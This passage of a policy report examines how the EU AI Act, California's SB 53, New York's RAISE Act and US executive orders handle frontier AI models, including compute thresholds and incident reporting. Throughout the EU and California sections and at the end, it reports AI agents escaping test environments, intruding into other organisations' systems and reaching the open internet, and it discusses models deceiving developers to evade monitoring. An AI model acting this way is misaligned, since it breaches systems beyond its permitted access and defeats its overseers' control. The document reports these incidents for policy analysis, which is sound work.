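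This is a capability trigger, and unlike Britain's AISI, the panel has a legal way to bring a test result to a regulator. But the panel did not exist when Anthropic announced Mythos. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reported that the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members around the beginning of June 2026, for two-year terms. No qualified alert seems to have become public since.

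Officials can also revise the general-purpose AI code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A new version could describe better hacking tests or tighter controls on agents without changing the act. Meta would still have to comply with the act, but it could do so another way.

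The act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code, but the code does not appear to have been formally revised yet. Instead, the AI Office has explained its existing measures at meetings with the signatories. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told the companies at a meeting on July 17, 2026, that data on how people use a model can help in assessing its risks, alongside pre-release tests.

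It also said that companies could use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let a developer judge a model by how much danger it adds to the models already available. This matters a lot for hacking, because after one company releases a capable model, each competitor could argue that another one makes little difference, and the total risk could keep rising without any single release appearing to cause it.

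### A hacking model below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold, and sells access to it in the EU. A foreign government institute then publishes tests in which the model takes over a simulated corporate network.

The threshold only creates a presumption, and a model below it still poses systemic risk under Article 51 if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model meets that test has to act first, by notifying the Commission within two weeks. But the definition does not make clear whether one exceptional skill is enough, so a developer whose model is outstanding at hacking and mediocre at everything else may well decide not to notify the Commission.

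Somebody else would then have to bring the evidence to the AI Office. The public complaints tool would not help, because it excludes the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An employee could report the model anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. A company that had built a product on the model could also complain, but only if it suspected the developer had broken its duties, and developers have few safety duties for models below the threshold. The scientific panel is in a better position, because it could take the institute's published results, check whether they applied to the version on sale in the EU, and issue a qualified alert.

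The AI Office would inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and could then ask the developer for documents under Article 91. If the answers were inadequate, the Office could test the model itself under Article 92 and demand access to it, including its source code. Article 92 allows an evaluation either to check a developer's compliance or to investigate the risks of a model that already counts as systemic, which this one does not yet. An alert would strengthen the case for testing the model at once, because Article 90 lets the Commission use these powers to assess the experts' concern. Without an alert, the Commission might have to designate the model first, based on the institute's tests, and run its own afterwards.

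After designation, the developer would have the same duties as the maker of a model above the threshold. If an evaluation gave serious and substantiated grounds for concern, the Commission could ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

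The whole sequence could take a few weeks if the published tests were good and the Commission was determined. It could also stall, since neither Article 52 nor Article 90 sets the Commission a deadline. Withdrawal would achieve little if people had already downloaded the model, because they would still have their copies. The Commission would also have much less power over a developer that offered nothing in the EU, even if the model attacked European systems from abroad. Australia's planned law may have the same limit.

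### The Digital Omnibus

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus on AI as the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act since its adoption. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and it came into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That took 250 days, which is quick for EU legislation.

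| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk uses, such as hiring | Rules due to apply from August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from December 2, 2026, including on systems without reasonable safeguards |
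| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies had to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models | AI Office could supervise them | AI Office alone supervises most of them, with power to inspect premises |
| Codes of practice | Commission could approve a code by a formal legal act | Commission publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate |

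The Commission proposed the postponement separately from the scheduled review, six months before publishing the first Article 112 report. That report mentions the package only as still under negotiation. The amending regulation cites delays in the technical standards for high-risk systems and in setting up the national bodies that would enforce the rules. Without the standards, a company that sells hiring software would have had to meet legal requirements before anyone had settled how to measure compliance.

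The new ban is a less clear-cut case. It closes the gap that the yearly report identified, and the amending regulation cites Article 112 in explaining the change. But Parliament approved the package on June 16 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), less than four weeks after the report came out. Public anger had started earlier, and in January the Commission had opened an investigation into X over sexual images from its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The review may have helped to justify the ban, but legislators would probably have acted without it.

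Supporters of the Omnibus can fairly call it a useful correction. Legislators noticed that an important part of the act was not ready and postponed it before companies had to comply. They also improved on the Commission's proposal by setting fixed dates. The proposal would have started most of the high-risk rules six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards were available, or in December 2027 at the latest, and companies could not have known when that confirmation would come.

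The case against it is that companies did not know whether the old date would hold until it had almost arrived. Negotiators failed to reach an expected agreement in April because of a dispute about regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The package came into force six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, while competitors that had ignored the deadline lost nothing. Both may now expect the next deadline to move too. The amending regulation acknowledges this risk by telling the Commission to have guidance and other support ready in time to avoid further delays.

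The delay was justified because so little was ready, but the EU's institutions helped cause the problem. The Commission requested the standards, and member states were responsible for setting up their enforcement bodies. Fixed dates will restore certainty only if that work is finished by December 2027.

The Omnibus also shows that a revision may have little to do with the latest risk. Parliament and the Council were amending the AI Act when Anthropic announced Mythos, but they did not add duties for models that can hack. They may have thought the existing duties were enough, or feared that a new dispute would make them miss the August deadline. The word "agentic" appears once in the 41-page regulation, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. Adopting Farrell's suggestion that frontier models should need approval before release would require another revision.

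### Access to Mythos and the first months of enforcement

The Commission negotiated for access to Mythos. Anthropic proposed in late May to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, use the model, and the Commission confirmed on June 1 that the two sides had met several times, as CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* reported. The talks then dragged on over how much access ENISA would get. The American government, which had at first opposed sharing the model with other governments, also had to agree, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. The EU had obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May with less difficulty.

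By September 10 ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counted the delay from the date that version was released to selected partners. The delay was 156 days when counted from the first Mythos announcement, and AISI had published its test results within six days of that announcement. ENISA still did not have the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Neither did AISI, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

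This comparison gives some support to ministers in Britain and Singapore who prefer voluntary access. The EU had a general AI law and waited much longer than Britain for the model. But the Commission could not enforce the relevant part of that law until August, and the American restrictions would have been an obstacle anyway. Even after August 2, the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access. It is therefore unclear from this episode whether the Commission could have obtained the model faster by demanding it.

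Expertise was another difference. In April Farrell noted that the AI Office still had no lead scientific adviser, although applications had opened in late 2024. He also criticised its contracts for technology specialists, which had to be renewed every year and could last six years at most. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget negotiations.

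Within a month of gaining its new powers, the AI Office used them to send formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose AI models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. The earlier date seems more likely, since August 29 was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents such developers.

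In one set of requests, on safety and security, the AI Office asked developers how they protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how they monitor them after release. These questions covered weaknesses that the summer's intrusions had exposed. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Another set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A request for information is an early step, and by early December the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or corrective order against any developer of a general-purpose model.

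Outside groups had wanted a faster start. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Soares that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with "silence". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape how the rules were enforced for years. Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

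In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, a duty that Australia and Britain are still considering. But the summer's intrusions may fall outside this duty, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

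The Commission could answer that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's network is operating in those conditions. It could also rely on the recital about systemic risk, which refers to a model's entire lifecycle. Farrell reads the act as applying from the earliest stage of training if the developer plans to release the model in the EU. A developer could reply that it never meant to sell the version that escaped and intended the test to stay inside a closed environment. If the Commission's reading fails, closing the gap would require new legislation, because the Commission cannot use its delegated powers to amend Article 2's exclusion for testing.

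## California: a yearly recommendation on which models the law should cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a state department to check every year whether the law still covers the right companies and models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and the department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department can only advise, and the state legislature must pass a bill to make any change, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold by delegated act.

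The first review already has to address a hard problem with how SB 53 identifies frontier models. The law goes by the amount of computation used to train them, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than the threshold amount.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. A company that trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

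Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must send the office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

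*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter touch than SB 1047, the broader bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, because companies can fill in the requirements as they establish best practices. SB 53 doesn't require models to reach a set level of safety. So when a model falls below the threshold, the main loss is information about its risks, which the developer doesn't have to disclose to anyone.

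### The Department of Technology's yearly report

Each year the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions of frontier models, frontier developers and large frontier developers. It must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, as well as the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. Its recommendations must align with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

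The department must also weigh whether a company can tell, preferably before it trains a model, if the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether people outside the company can verify the answer. The department can recommend criteria based on what models can do, as well as numerical ones, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

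The department's report goes to the legislature. In one example of how it handles such documents, the Assembly received a report on generative AI trials dated May 7 and passed it to the budget committee (California State Assembly, 2026). SB 53 doesn't require legislators to hold a hearing on the department's report, reply to it or introduce a bill.

California has twice come close to letting an agency change which models or developers the law covers, rather than only recommend changes. SB 1047 would have required yearly regulations to update the definition of a covered model, subject to the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly report, as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns.

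A reasonable argument for the change is that the Attorney General would have been deciding which companies the law covered and then suing them under it. But the legislature could have given the power to the Department of Technology instead. Now even a good recommendation will take a long time to become law. SB 53 was signed in late September and took effect on January 1. On the same calendar, a recommendation delivered on January 1, 2027, would not change the law until January 1, 2028. An urgency bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

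By early December 2026, with a few weeks left before the deadline, the department did not appear to have published its first report or opened a public consultation on it. California keeps a public tracker of the reports its agencies owe. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, which covers a separate SB 53 report about a public computing cluster, shows the due date and a space for the filing date. A missed deadline should therefore be easier to spot than in Hong Kong, though SB 53 sets no penalty if the department is late.

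### Incident summaries that may contain very little

Two other yearly reports should help legislators judge whether the law is working. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must summarise the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must summarise reports from whistleblowers. Both summaries are anonymised and go to the legislature and the governor. The first summaries will probably come too late to inform the first recommendations, which are due by the same date. But the law lets both offices share individual reports with other state agencies earlier.

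The larger problem is how the law defines a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

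The intrusions at Hugging Face and in Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report them under SB 53 unless the deception category applied. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The first official summary could leave out most of these incidents, and a legislator who read only that summary might underestimate how many there were.

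Incident reporting also started slowly. Since January 2026, developers have had to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Early that year, the Office of Emergency Services had posted only contact details on its website and had not released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

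The whistleblower reports may be more useful, because they can concern any foundation model from a frontier developer, including one below the compute threshold. But the law's special protection covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

### Claude models below 10^26

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) in response to an OpenAI proposal for shared limits on AI progress. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said the same of single training runs and added that some of the models had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

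This does not automatically put those models outside SB 53. The law adds the computation for the original training run to that for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning is the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to do things like write code. McCandlish's figure for a single run may leave that stage out, and it isn't clear whether Kaplan's includes it. The amount of later training needed to bring a model under the law depends on how far below the threshold it started:

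| Operations in the original run | Later training needed to pass 10^26 | Compared with the original run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | More than 2 × 10^25 | A quarter as much |
| 5 × 10^25 | More than 5 × 10^25 | The same amount |
| 2 × 10^25 | More than 8 × 10^25 | Four times as much |

Later training could easily push a model that started just below the threshold over it. A model that used "far fewer" operations would probably stay outside the law unless the developer used several times as many operations in later training as in the original run. If Kaplan's figures already include all later training, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under SB 53.

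The counting rule can also produce odd results. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the law doesn't cover the model. If the developer later updates it with another 2 × 10^25, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the law does cover it. But the law wouldn't cover a new, more capable model that the developer trained from scratch with better methods and only 6 × 10^25 operations. The definition also doesn't mention computation spent on a different, larger model whose outputs the developer uses as training data.

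Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because "most" allows for some models above the threshold and the definition includes any company that "has trained" one. But the main duties apply model by model, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold or include it in its safety framework. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, the developer to report incidents involving such a model.

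The immediate effect on Anthropic may be small, since it supported SB 53 and publishes long safety documents about its models anyway. But legislators passed the law partly because some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent, and the public must again rely on voluntary reporting for these models.

The committee's September 2025 analysis noted that the most advanced models generally need the most computation to train. It also said that more efficient training might reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model. Fifteen months later, that possible reduction looks more important than the general link between computation and capability.

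### Lower numbers, capability tests and company size

The choice of test matters a great deal for hacking. The table shows which of four imaginary models each approach would cover. The totals include later training, and the last column assumes a law that covers every foundation model from a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Model | Current threshold, 10^26 | Lower threshold, 10^25 | Test of hacking ability | Company revenue alone |
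|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's expert hacking model, 7 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large company's model with weak hacking skills, 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large company's cheap translation model, 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up's specialised hacking model, 5 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes | No |

Lowering the threshold would be the simplest change, and the EU already uses 10^25 operations, but the new threshold would start to go out of date before it took effect. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in January 2027, when the department's first report is due, and 2.5 × 10^25 in January 2028, when an ordinary bill based on that report would take effect. A threshold that was right for January 2027 would by then be twice as high as it should be.

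Compute thresholds also do badly on one of the department's own criteria, that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model is covered. McCandlish said that people often overestimate how much computing power Anthropic's models need. If outside researchers have been wrong about this, a state official would struggle to check a developer's claim that a model was just below the threshold. But a fixed number keeps older models covered, whereas the department's instruction to aim at models "at the frontier" could, like Australia's working description, drop older models that are still dangerous.

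A capability test would address the danger directly. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted, or more so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by his expert group, then advised that policymakers should be able to replace the measures that determine which models are covered, as well as update the numbers. Newsom nevertheless signed a law with the same 10^26 figure, which only another law can change.

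Choosing what to measure is difficult. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought this much better than compute alone because a large part of recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by thezvi, includes this comment and also points out that differences in data and in how models divide up text make the scores hard to compare between companies.

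Kaplan's figures show a more serious weakness. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit based on loss would have caught GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan preferred a mixture that included capability tests after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the companies. He was writing about how to pace AI development, not SB 53's definitions, but the same weakness would affect both.

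For hacking, a test like AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network would be more relevant than a general index. But another of the department's criteria is that a company can know before training whether the law applies, and such a test would make that harder. Somebody also has to run the test, and if the law covers only models that have already shown the capability in testing, developers have a reason not to test thoroughly.

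Using company size solves that part of the problem, because revenue is known before the year begins, and anyone can check it if the company publishes accounts. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, according to the research firm Sacra, more than nine times SB 53's revenue threshold for a large developer. A proposed ballot initiative took a related approach and would have created a commission to regulate companies that did substantial AI research in California and met certain tests of scale (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

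Revenue doesn't measure danger, though. A well-funded laboratory with no products could have almost no revenue and escape the law, while a large company would have to file documents about harmless models. A test based on spending would cover the laboratory, and SB 1047 would have used one, applying only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. But training costs fall along with the computation needed to reach a given capability, so the $100 million threshold would go out of date too.

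The best option is probably to use company size to decide which companies must test their models and report the results, and capability to decide which models need stronger safeguards. This would cover the first model in the table without imposing much on the maker of the translation model. The start-up would still fall outside the law unless legislators added a rule for any model with a dangerous test result, whoever made it. The legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

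### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives an agency somewhat more to do. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with a similar compute threshold and revenue test. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, compared with 15 days in California. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

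New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and must publish a yearly report. Through those rules, New York can adjust details, such as what developers have to report, without waiting for a bill. But an agency's rules cannot normally override a number that legislators wrote into a statute, so lowering the 10^26 threshold to cover models it misses would probably take a new law in New York as well.

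### Recommendations that arrived before the review

In California, an executive order that Governor Newsom issued in September 2026 has already overtaken the yearly review. It called for a study, which the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, prepared with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The governor's office released the study on November 18, more than six weeks before the department's own deadline.

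The study recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, license independent bodies to test models throughout development, and have the power to shut down a dangerous model immediately. A developer could challenge a shutdown order in court but would have to obey it unless a judge suspended it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the study would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, require companies to report more kinds of incident, and protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle. Reporting more kinds of incident could fix the nearly empty summary.

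Some of this is already under way. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors in September. This was sooner than Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had predicted in February, when he said rules on outside audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In the same week as the November study, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' cyberattacks, so a court may now have to decide some of the liability questions that the summer's intrusions raised.

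The recommendations are not binding. Legislators return on December 7 and can introduce bills then, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Federal challenges to state AI laws could still interfere. The Department of Technology's report should arrive just as legislators start work, so they are more likely to read it than most agency reports. They may also badly need it, because if the new bills reuse SB 53's definition of a frontier model, the state could gain the power to shut down a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not a more dangerous one trained with 6 × 10^25.

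## The United States government: reviews by executive order and a cybersecurity law with an expiry date

The US federal government has no general AI law. Since December 2025, President Donald Trump has used executive orders, which are instructions to the agencies he runs, to start a review of the states' AI laws and set up testing of frontier models before release. Congress has extended a cybersecurity law that helps companies share information about attacks, but only for a few months at a time. By December 5, 2026, the review had missed most of its deadlines, the testing was still officially voluntary, and the cybersecurity law was due to expire in six days.

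### A review of the states' laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after Congress had failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and requires the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws that conflict with it. At a minimum, the list must include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The second category could threaten California's SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure duties.

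Unlike Hong Kong's review, the American one looks only for rules that are too strict, so it can miss a law's benefits. A California law in force since January 2026, for example, stops a company from arguing in court that its AI system caused harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The law could help a victim of an escaped agent, but under the order, state laws are reviewed only for the burden they place on the industry.

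| Task | Who had to do it | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney General | January 10, 2026 | Formed on January 9 |
| Publish the list of onerous laws | Commerce Department | March 11 | Nothing public by April 24 |
| Set conditions that deny some broadband funds to states on the list | Commerce Department | March 11 | Nothing public by April 24 |
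| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11 | Draft statement on July 1 |
| Consider a national reporting standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission | Opening step due 90 days after the list | No list by April 24, so no deadline yet |
| Recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state laws | White House advisers | No date | Four-page framework on March 20 |

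The missing list delayed other work. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explained that the task force had not sued anyone partly because Commerce was supposed to identify the laws first. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) called the agencies' assignments tough and their timetable short, since they needed new policies that would survive in court. It is unclear whether Commerce has since published the list.

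Nobody outside the government could do much about the delay, because the order states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. The agencies therefore had to answer only to Trump. By contrast, the EU's institutions can sue the Commission if it skips a review.

The administration put pressure on states before the list came out. In February the White House sent a memo opposing a Utah bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) reports that the one-page memo called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reasons. The bill's sponsor, a Republican, wanted any national framework to come from Congress.

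The order's main example of a bad state law was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which banned algorithmic discrimination. Trump said the ban might force models to produce false results. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went to court over the act. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

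The lawsuits may have led Colorado to move faster, but Polis had already told legislators in 2024 that he had reservations about the act. The federal review lagged behind state law. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's draft statement, published in July, still used the Colorado law as an example. A review of other governments' laws can go out of date even if AI doesn't change, because those governments keep legislating.

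In August the Justice Department sided with xAI in another lawsuit, which challenges Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The EU had just added a similar ban to its AI Act.

The task force lasted about nine months as a separate body. Its "sole responsibility" under the December order was to challenge state AI laws. In a memorandum of October 13, Attorney General Todd Blanche merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force that also co-ordinates criminal cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body took over its staff and open matters, so the work on state laws can continue, but the new body must divide its attention among that work, fraud and foreign espionage.

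The administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override a state law, because an executive order cannot repeal one. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the president has limited power to attach new conditions to grants that Congress created. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made a similar objection to each federal attempt to override state law. Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

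In Congress, the leading bill on the subject is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As written, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. These cover much of SB 53 and of what California's November study proposed. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would turn the bill into a minimum standard and let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast noted that somebody would still have to decide which state laws are stricter.

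### Testing before release, by invitation

The second order was a direct response to Claude Mythos Preview. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement in April alarmed officials who had until then favoured deregulation. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for May 21 because he disliked the draft. SecurityWeek quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Drafts had asked developers for 90 days of early access to their models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the version he signed on June 2 asked for 30.

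Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework for developers. It would work roughly like this:

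1. A developer that is still working on a model asks the government whether the model counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

Unlike SB 53's computing threshold, this trigger is based directly on a model's hacking ability, and the NSA can change the threshold without waiting for a legislature. But the threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still makes sense, and developers cannot work out in advance whether a model will meet it.

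The order also states that nothing in the section on testing authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. A company can therefore release a model without offering it to the government first.

On August 4, officials met representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, to go through the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the White House shared the details only with the companies present. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to finish the framework. Three senior officials were leading the work, but the White House had put none of them in overall charge. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to ask what standards the government was using.

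Officials told the companies that the tests would not cover open-weight models for now. This is a large gap, because users can remove such a model's safeguards. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, was already close to the best American models in some areas, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. A practical reason for leaving out open-weight models is that a Chinese developer is unlikely to give the NSA early access, but American companies release such models too.

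For the companies it did cover, the programme was less voluntary than the order suggested. In June, weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with foreign nationals because it feared that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic temporarily switched off access to both models and made changes before the government lifted the restriction. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request to a few partners, whom officials approved one at a time. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said companies had no real room to refuse once the White House saw a national security risk.

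Officials could therefore stop or slow a release without a new statute, which is an advantage of the American approach for anyone who thinks these models are dangerous. The companies complained that the decisions were inconsistent, and their complaint was reasonable because they had no rule to check their compliance against.

The order also dealt with defence, giving the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies, infrastructure operators and agencies could co-ordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. That was 12 days late, far better than Commerce did with its list.

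The order also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It could not change what prosecutors have to prove, so the problem of intent remains. The new Justice Department task force will write guidance on prosecuting crimes that involve AI and advise on legislation, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This is the closest the federal government has come to reviewing its hacking law, though the task force is supposed to favour proposals that avoid "burdensome regulation".

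### From testing to a "morally binding" accord

The summer's intrusions happened during internal tests, so a framework built around release dates would probably not have caught the agents behind them. In late September, OpenAI again halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one reached the open internet.

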